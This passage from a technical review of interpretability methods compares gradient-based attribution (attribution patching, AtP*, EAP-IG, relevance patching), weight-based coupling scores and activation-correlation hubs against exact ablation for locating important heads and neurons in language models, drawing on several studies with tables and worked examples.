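| Attribution patching, gradient from the clean prompt | −0.06 |
| Attribution patching, gradient from the contrasting prompt | −2.52 |
| Average of gradients at five points between the prompts | −2.83 |
| Exact change in p, then the gradient | −2.63 |

The estimate in the third row is nearly right only because the curve is fairly steep at s = −2. If s were −6 on the contrasting prompt, the curve would be flat at both ends and both estimates would fail.

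Kramár and colleagues found this problem in Pythia-12B when they compared each component's rank by true patching effect with its rank by attribution patching. Attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low, often ones whose patch changed the attention proportions a lot. Their improved method, AtP\*, recalculates the proportions exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network, as in the last row of the table. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. It removed most of the false negatives in their Pythia-12B example. However, the correction applies only to the scores of the queries and keys. The gradient for an earlier neuron that acts by changing a later head's key still passes through the flat part of the curve.

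Integrated gradients handle flat regions by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Researchers were already scoring hidden neurons this way in 2018, and called the score neuron conductance. EAP-IG, the version of EAP that uses integrated gradients, creates these points by mixing the two prompts' token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) in varying proportions. It then multiplies the average gradient by the component's change in activation. With five points, the usual number, the estimate in the example is within 8% of the true value if s moves evenly from −2 to 6. In a real network s may move unevenly, because mixing the embeddings changes every component at once and produces inputs that correspond to no text.

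### Cancelling effects

A component's total effect is the sum of its direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later components. When the two nearly cancel, a small percentage error in either one can be almost as large as the total. For example, if patching a component has a direct effect of +2.0 and an indirect effect of −1.8, the total is +0.2. If the linear approximation overstates the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −1.98, and the estimated total is 0.02, a tenth of the true value. Self-repair creates this pattern because later components offset the direct effect. Gradient scores are therefore least reliable for some of the components whose importance ablation already understates.

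The second part of AtP\*, called GradDrop, breaks up the cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the scores. Suppose the network has 12 layers and the indirect effect above runs entirely through one of them. Blocking that layer gives a score of 2.0, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.02. The scores add up to 2.2, and GradDrop divides by 11 instead of 12 to make up for the zero, which gives 0.2. This equals the true effect only by coincidence, since GradDrop is meant to keep such components from scoring near zero, not to measure their effects accurately.

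Kramár and colleagues checked whether cancellation explained the three worst false negatives that GradDrop had corrected among the neurons. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median ratio of 0.77 among components with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so direct and indirect effects can't have cancelled, though two indirect effects might have cancelled each other.

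The AtP\* paper compares methods by patching components in the order each method ranks them and counting the forward passes needed to find those with the largest true effects. A perfect order would need one pass per component found. Attribution patching beat all the other fast methods tested, and AtP\* improved on it, although the extra backward passes make GradDrop look worse when only a few components are wanted. To check for missed components, the paper also proposes patching random groups of low-scoring components together and using the results to bound the probability that a large effect remains among them.

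### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) changes the backward pass instead of averaging it. It still multiplies the activation difference by a gradient, but at certain steps it replaces the derivative with a rule that passes credit back more evenly. For an activation function f, the rule uses the ratio f(u)/u in place of the slope. For example, SiLU, a common activation function, reaches its minimum at about u = −1.28. Its slope there is zero, so an ordinary gradient passes no credit back to whatever produced u, but RelP does because the ratio is 0.22. RelP needs only one backward pass, so it takes less compute than EAP-IG.

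The version in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* also treats attention proportions as constants during the backward pass. This avoids the saturated softmax, but a component then gets no credit for changing where later heads attend. In the example above, a component that affected the answer only through the patched key would score zero.

### Agreement on single heads

Molchanov and colleagues made their comparison in an image network. The most informative recent comparison for transformers is *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026), which checks attribution scores against exact ablation for every head in Qwen3-14B, a language model with 40 layers of 40 heads. The model reads a hospital discharge summary and a list of 5,651 diagnosis codes, then writes the applicable codes one character at a time. Saha Roy measured how much each head contributed to the model's preference for the character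 it wrote over the alternatives, and also mean-ablated all 1,600 heads one by one at ten such decisions in one document.

| | Faulty code | Corrected code |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of attribution scores with exact effects | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Effect captured by the top 20 heads, as a share of the exact top 20's | 48% | 92% |
| Correlation of integrated gradients with exact effects | 0.22 | 0.63 |

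The faulty code had cut every path through a later attention layer, so it missed much of each head's indirect effect. This error is the gradient version of the misplaced hook that Huang found in ablation code. Saha Roy calls the gradient screen "only moderately faithful", which fits the first column much better than the second. A structural score with a correlation of 0.5 would have beaten the faulty gradients.

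Even with the corrected code, the rank correlation was only 0.51. Noise probably accounts for much of the difference. Repeating an identical forward pass on his hardware gave slightly different results, and at each decision only 71 to 397 of the 1,600 heads had effects clearly larger than that variation. The exact order of the other 1,200 or more heads is therefore unreliable, and no score could reproduce it. The gradient screen still placed 16 of the true top 20 heads in its own top 20. Any test of a structural score on these heads should likewise compare both the top of the ranking and the full ranking.

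Integrated gradients did worse than the plain gradient here, although they were designed to improve on it. Saha Roy suggests that interpolating every layer at once pushes the model into states it never normally reaches. The test covered only ten decisions from a single document, so the result may not hold generally, but it shows that a more elaborate gradient method isn't necessarily more accurate. A simpler score, each head's direct effect on the output, had almost no correlation with the head's exact effect (between −0.11 and +0.07). This suggests that structural scores based on how strongly a head writes towards the answer may be poor predictors, at least for this task.

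A moderately accurate ranking can still find heads that matter. For characters after the first in each code, Saha Roy ranked the heads by attribution alone, using the faulty code. Ablating the top eight removed 78% of the model's preference for the character it wrote in the median document, while ablating eight random heads removed none. For the first character, he used attribution to choose candidates and ablated about 48 heads at each decision instead of 1,600, which is 3% of the work of a full sweep. A structural screen would be worth using instead only if it found the same heads with fewer checks.

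### Forcing attention instead of removing it

In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) tested gradients against a different intervention. They studied translations that depend on earlier sentences, such as choosing the right German pronoun for "it". For each head, they forced 99% of its attention from the ambiguous word onto a word that could resolve the ambiguity, and measured the change in accuracy. They then tested whether the gradient with respect to that attention proportion predicted the change. One of the models, EuroLLM 1.7B, has 384 heads, so testing each head on ten relations between words meant 3,840 combinations.

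They describe the correlations as moderate to strong. They also report average precision, which is 1 if the ranking puts every combination that clearly raised accuracy ahead of all the others, and falls as others are ranked above them. With the best loss function, average precision ranged from 0.45 to 0.68 across models and datasets. On the main EuroLLM 1.7B test, it was 0.54 with the best loss but 0.005 with the ordinary loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct word. The ordinary loss falls whenever the correct word's probability rises, while accuracy depends on whether that word is more probable than the alternatives. A structural score could easily look better than gradients in an experiment that used the wrong loss.

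Maka and colleagues also had to average the gradients over many examples. The gradient on a single example often changed sign as they forced a head's attention from 1% to 99%, while the total over the dataset fell or rose steadily. On the names task from earlier, where they measured the logit difference instead of accuracy, the gradients had a Pearson correlation of 0.67 and a rank correlation of 0.69 with the effects of forcing attention. The top 3% of the ranking included every combination that raised the logit difference by more than 0.60.

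These numbers don't measure agreement with ablation. Forcing a head to attend to a useful word shows whether the head could help, whereas ablation shows whether the model currently depends on it. The experiment also tests one score that needs neither gradients nor interventions, the average attention a head already gives the relevant word. Many heads with high average attention brought no gain when forced to attend more. Two that the researchers examined more closely also caused no significant loss when forced to attend less, which suggests that other heads perform the same function.

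For EuroLLM 9B, computing the gradients and then testing the top 3% of combinations took 175 GPU hours, compared with an estimated 5,824 for testing them all. The tests took most of those 175 hours, so a structural screen that avoided the backward pass but left the same number of combinations to test would save very little time.

### Two gradient methods, two different circuits

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares EAP-IG with RelP on five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, the names task and science questions. The researchers scored every attention head and MLP block on 1,000 examples of each task. They defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They did the same for individual MLP neurons.

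On the same example, the two methods' component scores had an average rank correlation of 0.36. Their circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either), less than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. Agreement with gradients therefore depends on which gradient method is used, and a structural score that matched one of these methods could look inaccurate against the other.

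Some of the disagreement may come from the direction of patching. EAP-IG estimated the effect of patching contrasting activations into the clean run, while RelP estimated the effect of patching clean activations into the contrasting run. As the four-unit network showed, the two directions can rank redundant components quite differently. The comparison also doesn't show which method is more accurate, because the researchers didn't patch the components one at a time to check.

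They did ablate whole circuits, and compared the damage with that from removing random components:

necessity = (accuracy without a random control set − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy

They also calculated a specificity gap, which is the drop in accuracy from removing a task's own circuit minus the average drop from removing the other tasks' circuits. The table gives averages over all models and tasks.

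| | Ablation | EAP-IG, heads and MLPs | RelP, heads and MLPs | EAP-IG, neurons | RelP, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | zero | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Necessity | mean | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Specificity gap (points) | zero | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap (points) | mean | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

At the level of heads and MLP blocks, removing a task's EAP-IG circuit did far more damage than removing its control set, but removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. These circuits consist largely of MLP blocks that every task needs. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, though fewer than 5% of the neurons in a typical example's list belonged to the task's circuit.

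The high necessity scores of the EAP-IG circuits warrant some caution. The researchers meant each control set to have the same number of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit, drawn from outside it. But the addition circuit contains about 24 of the 26 MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B and all 28 in Llama-3.2-3B. Too few blocks remain to build a matching control, so the necessity scores in these cases must partly reflect the difference between removing MLP blocks and removing attention heads. RelP picked fewer MLP blocks, which may partly explain why its circuits scored so much lower.

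The choice between zero and mean ablation barely changed the results. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy drops under the two ablations correlated at 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP blocks, with both EAP-IG and RelP. For neuron circuits, they correlated at 0.86 with EAP-IG and 0.80 with RelP. This doesn't contradict Li and Janson, who found that zero ablation ranked single components quite differently from other replacements. Removing a large share of a model's MLP blocks does severe damage whatever replaces them, so similar accuracy drops are weak evidence that zero and mean ablation would rank individual components similarly.

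A circuit shared across examples can also miss components that gradients identify on individual examples. The researchers repeated the analysis in Gemma 2 2B using features, which are directions in the residual stream extracted by a separately trained network. Removing the 256 features in the names-task circuit left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top 10% lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by more than 100,000. The researchers conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while those that identify the correct name vary between examples. A structural score that gives each component a single number would also miss this variation.

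### Methods that look structural

*Beyond Patching* proposes a method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, that finds important components from the geometry of gradients. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each example of a task, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights on several paraphrases, and average the results.
2. In each layer, separately for attention and MLPs, stack these averages into a matrix and use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of their variation.
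3. Score each component by its share of those directions, adjusted for its number of weights, and multiply by how consistently the layer's gradients point the same way across examples.

This report classes the method as a gradient score because the matrix it decomposes consists entirely of loss gradients. It can sound structural because singular directions are also a common tool for analysing weights alone. The score doesn't estimate ablation damage either. Its consistency factor uses gradients scaled to the same length, so a layer with tiny but consistent gradients can score as highly as one with large gradients.

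The method's advantage over EAP is that it needs only paraphrases of a prompt, not a carefully matched contrasting prompt. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, it performed comparably to or better than the EAP methods at finding components whose replacement changes the model's output. On the names task in GPT-2 small, every head in the top-ten slices of its ranking belonged to the circuit researchers had found by hand (a precision of 1.0). This result covers only the top of a ranking of 168 components. The hand-found circuit contains many more than ten heads, so the method could still have ranked some of them low.

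Contextual decomposition, which *Beyond Patching* lists among other methods that need no contrasting prompts, avoids gradients. It splits each activation into the part that came from a chosen component and everything else, then carries both parts forward through the network, with special rules for splitting nonlinear steps. The component's part of the final logit is its estimated contribution. The method is not structural, because it follows a particular computation from given inputs to a chosen answer. But it is a direct alternative to a structural score whose only advantage is that it needs no gradients.

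## Can the weights alone show which components matter?

All gradient methods, as well as contextual decomposition, require running inputs through the network. The size of a component's outgoing weights can be measured without inputs, but it doesn't show whether any later component responds to what that component writes. A neuron could write a long vector into the residual stream in a direction that no later component reads, and deleting the neuron would not change the network's output. Newer weight-based scores therefore compare pairs of components, measuring how well the directions one writes match the directions the other reads.

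### Coupling between a writer and a reader

Elhage and colleagues introduced a measure of this kind, the composition score, to test whether one attention head reads what an earlier head wrote. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, extends it to neurons and to the matrices at the model's input and output, and calls it the coupling coefficient:

C = ||RW||_F / (||R||_F ||W||_F)

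W is the writer's matrix, which maps the writer's input to what it adds to the stream. R is the matrix that the later component, the reader, applies to the stream. The Frobenius norm, ||·||_F, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. RW is the combined effect of writing and then reading, and dividing by the norms of R and W keeps C between 0 and 1. Each pair of heads has three coefficients because the later head reads the stream separately for its queries, its keys and its values (the content it copies from the positions it attends to).

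Neurons are the simplest case, because each one reads along a single direction and writes along a single direction. If the first neuron writes along w and the second reads along r, RW is the number r · w. C is |r · w| divided by the product of the vectors' lengths, which is the absolute cosine of the angle between them. If both vectors have length 1 and C is 0.5, raising the first neuron's activation by 1 shifts the second neuron's weighted sum by 0.5 (ignoring layer normalisation).

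A head reads and writes along many directions at once, 64 in GPT-2 small. Wang proves that its C² is a weighted average of squared cosines:

C² = the sum, over all pairs of directions k and l, of p(k) × q(l) × cos²θ(k, l)

Here p(k) is the share of the reader's squared weight on its k-th input direction, q(l) is the share of the writer's squared weight on its l-th output direction, and θ(k, l) is the angle between those two directions. Each set of shares sums to 1.

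This gives a simple chance level. The squared cosines between a fixed direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1. If the fixed direction is random, no axis is special, so each squared cosine averages 1/d. A weighted average of such terms also averages 1/d, whatever the weights, so

E[C²] = 1/d

for any reader and writer with random relative orientation. GPT-2 small has d = 768, which makes the chance level of C² about 0.0013 and the typical cosine between two random directions about 0.036.

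Wang compared this with all 623 million pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small in which the first could feed the second. By chance, about 14 pairs should have an absolute cosine above 0.2, and none should exceed 0.5 (the expected number is 4 × 10⁻⁴¹). Wang found 140,927 pairs above 0.2 and 2,066 above 0.5, so training evidently aligned some neurons with others.

C gives higher scores to narrow channels, which makes head scores harder to interpret. Two heads that match perfectly across 64 equally strong directions have a C² of only 1/64, so C is 0.125. If they match perfectly along just one of the 64, that match adds 1/4,096 to C², less than a fifth of the chance level. *Talking Heads* (2024) found channels this narrow, with query and value signals between heads in subspaces of one or two dimensions, though it didn't find the same for keys. Whether a broad match counts as strong or weak is partly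 a choice, and *formalizing composition*, a forum post, examines the Frobenius formula as a candidate definition. Wang notes that another normalisation would give the maximum score to a pair that matches equally in all 768 directions, whose C is exactly at chance.

An early comparison with ablation gave mixed results. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) compares composition scores with the results of ablating paths between the heads of two layers. Both show the main connections, but the composition scores are much noisier.

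### A map of every connection

Wang computed C for every eligible pair of components in seven models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. On one consumer graphics card, this took 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for the largest model. The spread of C² under random orientation depends on the singular values of the two matrices, so he converted each head pair's C² into a number of standard deviations from chance.

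In a randomly initialised model, only 2–3% of head pairs had coupling more than two standard deviations above chance, and as many were that far below. After training, 70–89% were that far above or below chance. In GPT-2 small, 55% of pairs were coupled through keys more strongly than chance and 34% more weakly. Through values, 25% were coupled more strongly and 65% more weakly. In two Pythia models, strong coupling appeared within the first thousand training steps, and most of the unusually weak coupling appeared later.

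If nearly half of all head pairs are significantly above chance, significance can't identify the important ones. Wang therefore compared each pair's C with the median for other trained pairs of the same type and the same distance apart in layers. Using a measure of spread that extreme pairs barely affect, he kept the pairs that were unusually far above it, at a false discovery rate of 5%. This left 1,051 of GPT-2 small's 28,512 possible head connections.

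Wang then grouped the heads into communities using the Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding clusters in graphs. He linked two heads if at least one of the three channels between them passed the test, and weighted the link by the number of channels that passed. The algorithm searches for groups with more link weight inside them than expected from their heads' total link weights. It divided 133 of the 144 heads into five communities of 19 to 38 heads. The boundaries shifted somewhat when he reran it with different random seeds, but one community always contained all five of the model's main induction heads, which copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

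### Ablating a community

Wang tested that community on pure copying. The model receives 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens. It can predict only the second block, by copying the first, so the difference in loss between the blocks measures how much copying helps. Mean-ablating the community's 30 heads removed 94.7% of this difference. Ablating random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed 2–3%.

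Wang used more than the weights to choose this community. The weight analysis produced five candidate communities, and Wang ablated the one containing five heads already known from their attention patterns to do induction. Those five heads alone accounted for 60.8% of the copying, so the test of the map is whether the other 25 heads matter too.

| Heads ablated in GPT-2 small | Copying lost |
|---|---|
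| Five induction heads | 60.8% |
| Head 11 of layer 4 | 1.9% |
| Other 24 heads in the community | 13.5% |
| Those 24 and head 11 of layer 4 | 72.9% |
| Whole community | 94.7% |

Head 11 of layer 4 attends to the previous token, and it has the highest key coupling of any head into all five induction heads. Ablating it alone removes 1.9% of the copying. Ablating the other 24 heads removes 13.5%, but ablating it along with them removes 72.9%. It is redundant in the same way as units a and b in the four-unit network, so ablating it alone greatly understates its effect once its backups are gone. The coupling coefficient identified it without any ablation. A single-ablation ranking might still have placed it fairly high, since none of the random heads Wang ablated from the same layer removed more than 0.6%.

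Wang repeated the community ablation in five more models, with two kinds of control. A layer-matched control has the same number of heads in each layer as the community. A size-matched control has the same total number of heads, which can come from any layer but must be outside the community.

| Model | Heads in community | Copying lost | Layer-matched control | Size-matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
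| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

(Losses above 100% mean that the model predicted the second block worse than the first.)

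The result is convincing in GPT-2 small and medium, and reasonably so in Pythia-160m. In GPT-Neo, almost any ablation destroys copying, and Wang doesn't count it as evidence. In GPT-2 large, the ablation also raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so it damaged far more than copying. (A nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural, and a rise of 1 nat divides the probability of the right token by 2.7.)

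Pythia-2.8B is the hardest case to interpret. Its community holds 43% of the model's heads and more than half of the heads in 17 of its 32 layers. No layer-matched control can avoid the community, because those layers don't have enough other heads. Wang's layer-matched control took 222 of its 443 heads from the community, and ablating all 443 destroyed 90.5% of the copying. This may be because the ablation removed half the community, or because removing that many heads from those layers breaks copying whichever heads they are. The size-matched control avoids the overlap, and ablating it destroyed only 2.9% of the copying, even though it removed about three quarters of the heads outside the community. The model can therefore copy without most of those heads, but they are disproportionately in layers where the community has fewer heads. Neither control separates the effect of belonging to the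 community from the effect of position in the network. Even if one did, a group containing 43% of the heads would not locate the copying mechanism very precisely.

All of these controls are random. Wang didn't ablate the 30 heads with the highest gradient scores, or the 30 with the largest single-ablation effects, so the experiments show that the map beats chance but not whether it beats those rankings.

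He also ranked neurons by their total squared coupling to GPT-2 small's five induction heads. Ablating the top 1,000 (2.7% of the model's neurons) removed 19.5% of the copying, while no random set with the same number of neurons in each layer removed more than 0.9%. Ablating the top 100 removed only 0.6%. Here the weights do rank components usefully, once a behavioural test has identified the induction heads.

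### Two directions in the residual stream

Wang looked for directions of the residual stream that matter to the whole model, rather than scoring pairs. For each direction, he summed the squared coupling to every head's query, key, value and output matrices and to the matrices at the model's input and output. He took the ten perpendicular directions with the highest totals as candidates, then chose the two most strongly coupled to position relative to their coupling to token identity, reasoning that induction depends on tracking positions. He deleted this two-dimensional subspace by subtracting its part of the stream before every layer and before the final logits.

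The deletion removed 82–96% of the copying in six models, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3%. A tougher comparison is deleting the two directions along which the model's activations vary most on ordinary text, found by principal component analysis (PCA).

| Model | Weight-based pair: copying lost | Weight-based pair: rise in text loss (nats) | Activation PCA: copying lost | Activation PCA: rise in text loss (nats) |
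|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 | 87.4% | 7.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 | 88.5% | 7.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 | 86.6% | 3.4 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | 8.1 | 42.0% | 3.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 | 78.0% | 7.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 | 84.5% | 8.2 |

In five of the six models, the weight-based pair and activation PCA removed similar amounts of copying. In the GPT-2 models, the weight-based pair was more specific to copying because it did much less damage to predictions on ordinary text, but in the Pythia models it did more damage than activation PCA. A rise of 8.1 nats divides the typical probability of the right next token by more than 3,000, so the model has lost much more than its ability to copy.

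The Pythia results also depend on activations. GPT-2 has a matrix of learned position vectors, so its coupling to position can be computed from the weights. Pythia encodes position inside its attention calculation, so Wang had to estimate the position directions by running random tokens through the model. Candidates had to be chosen by their coupling to position, at least in Pythia-160m, where deleting the two with the highest totals removed only 46% of the copying. Finding the right pair therefore depended as much on knowing what the task required as on the weights.

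### Possible channels and used channels

On a given input, a reader receives RWu from a writer, where u is whatever the writer has read. The weights fix R and W, but u depends on the input. If the writer responds only to a pattern that never occurs, RWu is always zero, however large C is. A head also writes almost nothing useful to a position if it attends to the wrong place, and a third component may write the opposite vector and cancel the writer's output. Dividing by the norms also removes the scale of the weights. Halving all of a component's weights reduces its effect on the network but doesn't change any of its coupling coefficients.

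The dormant unit d from the four-unit network could therefore be strongly coupled to a later component and still have no effect on any available data. Wang accepts this limit, writing that the map "charts potential connectivity, not traffic". He also measured activations on ordinary text, where neuron pairs with cosines above 0.5 had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. Most of these connections are evidently not dormant, but showing this required running the model on real text.

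### The dose axis

A more direct check is to change one component's output and see which later components respond. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) did this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, using four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether statements were true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claimed fact.

They first looked for components that carry the verdict, using patching, and found one or two neurons in each model that together accounted for 53–57% of it. They call these the core. Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the partner. The dose λ sets the neuron to

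activation = (a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 puts it at the midpoint, where it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and −1 gives it the value from the partner. Every ablation replaces the activation with some value v, so every ablation has a dose:

λ(v) = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Mean ablation sets it to 2, which is a dose of 0 on both statements. Resample ablation sets it to 3 or 1, so the dose is +1 or −1. Zero ablation gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, because 0 is twice as far below the midpoint as the false statement's activation is. On the false statement the dose is +2, so zero ablation doubles the signal it should remove. Real activations vary more. Mean ablation of the core neurons gave a dose near 0 on average, but as large as 5.1 on a pair whose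 activations, a and a′, were close together.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much later components contributed to the verdict at each dose. They held the core at the dose, replaced the later component's activation with its value on the partner statement, and recorded how far the margin between the right and wrong answers fell. For doses from −1 to +1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

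contribution of r at dose λ = own(r) + γ(r) × λ

The slope γ measures how strongly r is coupled to the core. The intercept, own(r), is what r contributes when the core carries no signal, and it can differ between true and false statements. A component is a relay if its slope is positive, meaning it passes on the core's signal, and a counterweight if its slope is negative, meaning it works against that signal.

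Suppose a counterweight has an intercept of 0.5 and a slope of −1. It contributes −0.5 in the intact model, +0.5 when the core is at the midpoint, and +1.5 when the core has its partner's value. A researcher who compared only the intact model with an ablated one would see the component switch from opposing the answer to supporting it, which looks like self-repair. On this account, the same linear relationship produces all three values, so no new mechanism has been activated.

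The components they tested were mostly neurons, with some output channels of attention heads and some singular directions. They chose these components from the weights by looking for outputs that raise or lower words such as "true", "lie" or "wrong". Of the 81 that come after a core neuron, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. This is good evidence of a smooth response rather than a switch, though other gentle curves would probably have passed too. Beyond −1 the response levels off and the law no longer holds.

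### Predicting coupling strength from the weights

Ahmad and colleagues then asked whether the weights predict the size of γ. Their score, wiring alignment, is the largest absolute cosine between the vector a core neuron writes and any vector the later component uses to read the stream. This is the same as the rank-one coupling coefficient. They expressed it as the number of standard deviations above the average for 2,000 random readers in the same layer.

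| Model | Components | Rank correlation of wiring alignment with the size of γ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 20 | 0.55 |
| Mistral-7B | 23 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 0.82 |

These correlations are high for a score that uses no data, and the same relationship appeared in four separately trained models. Wiring alignment also had rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.86 with the size of each component's contribution in the intact model, which is an ordinary patching effect. That result may be more useful for predicting importance. Ahmad and colleagues regard it as a complication because this contribution equals own + γ, so they can't tell which part the weights predict.

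The score predicts strength but not sign. It uses absolute cosines, so a relay and a counterweight with equally strong coupling can get the same score, even though the relay supports the core's signal and the counterweight opposes it. The score also only ranks components, without predicting how large γ will be.

In a related case, the weights alone show the sign of a neuron's effect. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, measure how strongly each neuron writes along or against the direction it reads. Every MLP block they measured has a small set of strongly coupled neurons. In models whose initial weights favour neither sign, almost all of these neurons write against the direction that activates them. Reversing what they write pushed the model's output towards common tokens, so they affect behaviour. But the coupling only describes a neuron's effect on its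 own input direction, and doesn't show whether the neuron helps or hurts a particular answer.

Wiring alignment also covers only the direct value pathway, from the core's output to the content that a later component reads. It can't detect an effect that works by changing where a later head attends. On the names task in GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues took two heads that copy the correct name as the core and measured its coupling to ten later heads. The composition score for queries had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the size of γ, while the scores for keys and values had correlations of about −0.25. A researcher who checked only the value pathway would have missed the relationship. The query result makes sense because the core could affect where later heads attend, but it needs to be replicated, since there were only ten heads and three channels to choose from.

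Indirect routes also cause errors. One of the ten heads received the core's signal largely through another head. When Ahmad and colleagues held both the core and that intermediate head fixed, the slope went from −0.07 to −0.27. Without this head, the query correlation rises to 0.92.

The main limit for data-free ranking is that wiring alignment is relative to a core, and finding the core took interventions. Ahmad and colleagues measured every candidate's contribution in the intact model before deciding which neurons formed the core, so they already had the patching effects that the weights could have predicted. The score would save work if a researcher already knew one important neuron and wanted to rank thousands of later ones. However, Ahmad and colleagues tested it only on components with truth-related outputs and didn't compare it with a gradient score for the same components.

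### Adding a forward pass

Combining the weights with the activations from a normal run can show which channels a model uses, without gradients or interventions. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) do this with a linear graph in *Every Component Is a Lookup*. They run the model once on a prompt and hold each head's attention proportions and each neuron's activation at their actual values. Each of these is computed from match scores or weighted sums, which add up over everything that earlier components wrote. The method can therefore divide the credit for an output among the components that produced it, divide each component's credit among those that fed it, and continue back to the input tokens.

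An earlier component adds a vector to the stream at each position. To measure the strength of its connection to a later head, the method calculates how much these vectors changed the head's match score at each position and takes the standard deviation of the changes. It uses the standard deviation because softmax ignores any amount added equally to all positions. Unlike the coupling coefficient, which depends on everything a component could write, this score depends on what the component actually wrote.

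Chen and colleagues added up these strengths over 1,000 sentences and compared the totals with the effects of an ablation that subtracts a component's output from the input of all later attention layers, or of all later MLP layers. In five Pythia models, the average rank correlation within layers was 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs. But the researchers tested only about five components per layer and chose them to cover the full range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get than it would be among all components. They also report no comparison with the length of the component's output, which might predict much of the same damage.

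Chen and colleagues tested the credit ranking on known circuits in GPT-2 small. In the greater-than task, the model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 32. Other researchers had already used patching to find the circuit and work out which components feed which. Chen and colleagues started from components in that circuit and ranked everything upstream by the credit it received. Components of the known circuit tended to rank higher, with a median rank of 10 compared with 22 for the rest, but about half of their placements were outside the top ten, in lists of 31 to 74. Some known connections ranked far down, including one head that feeds the MLP in layer 8, which came 44th of 74.

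Besides the weights, this ranking needs a forward pass on each prompt, a target to explain (here, the valid years minus the invalid ones) and a component to start from. In this test the starting components came from the patched circuit, so the 10 and 22 don't measure how well the method would find the circuit without already knowing part of it.

Credit also differs from causal effect. Heads in the first layer receive a lot of credit on almost any prompt, whether or not the task is present. On the names task, Chen and colleagues could identify these heads by running matched prompts in which no name repeats. Credit fell sharply on those prompts for the real circuit's heads but hardly changed for the first-layer heads. They had no matched prompts for the greater-than task, so they left out the first layer. The median ranks were then 8 for the known circuit and 14 for the rest, so part of the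 original gap came from the circuit's own first-layer components.

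## Do structural measures of a running network find the components that matter?

The weights show which channels exist but not which ones a network uses. Some researchers therefore look for structure in recordings of the units' activity while the network processes text, rather than in the weights.

### From activations to hubs

The most common method comes from neuroscience, where researchers link two brain regions if their activity rises and falls together. Applied to a language model, it has three steps. Record the activation of every unit in a layer at each token of a text, compute the Pearson correlation between every pair of units, and keep only the strong correlations as links. A unit's degree is then

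degree(i) = the sum, over all units j linked to i, of |correlation of i and j|

and the units with the highest degree are the hubs. Suppose a layer has four units, p, q, r and s, and reads four tokens.

| Unit | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Average activation | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.41 |
| q | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| r | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
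| s | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Subtracting each unit's average from its activations leaves (2, 0, 0, −2) for p and (1, 1, −1, −1) for q. The token-by-token products of these lists add up to 4, and dividing by the lists' Euclidean lengths (√8 and 2) gives a correlation of 0.71. The correlation of p with r is also 0.71, while that of q with r is 0. Unit s correlates at 0.33 with p and at 0.24 with both q and r, so a cutoff of 0.5 removes all its links. The hub is p because it is linked to both q and r, although s has the largest activations.

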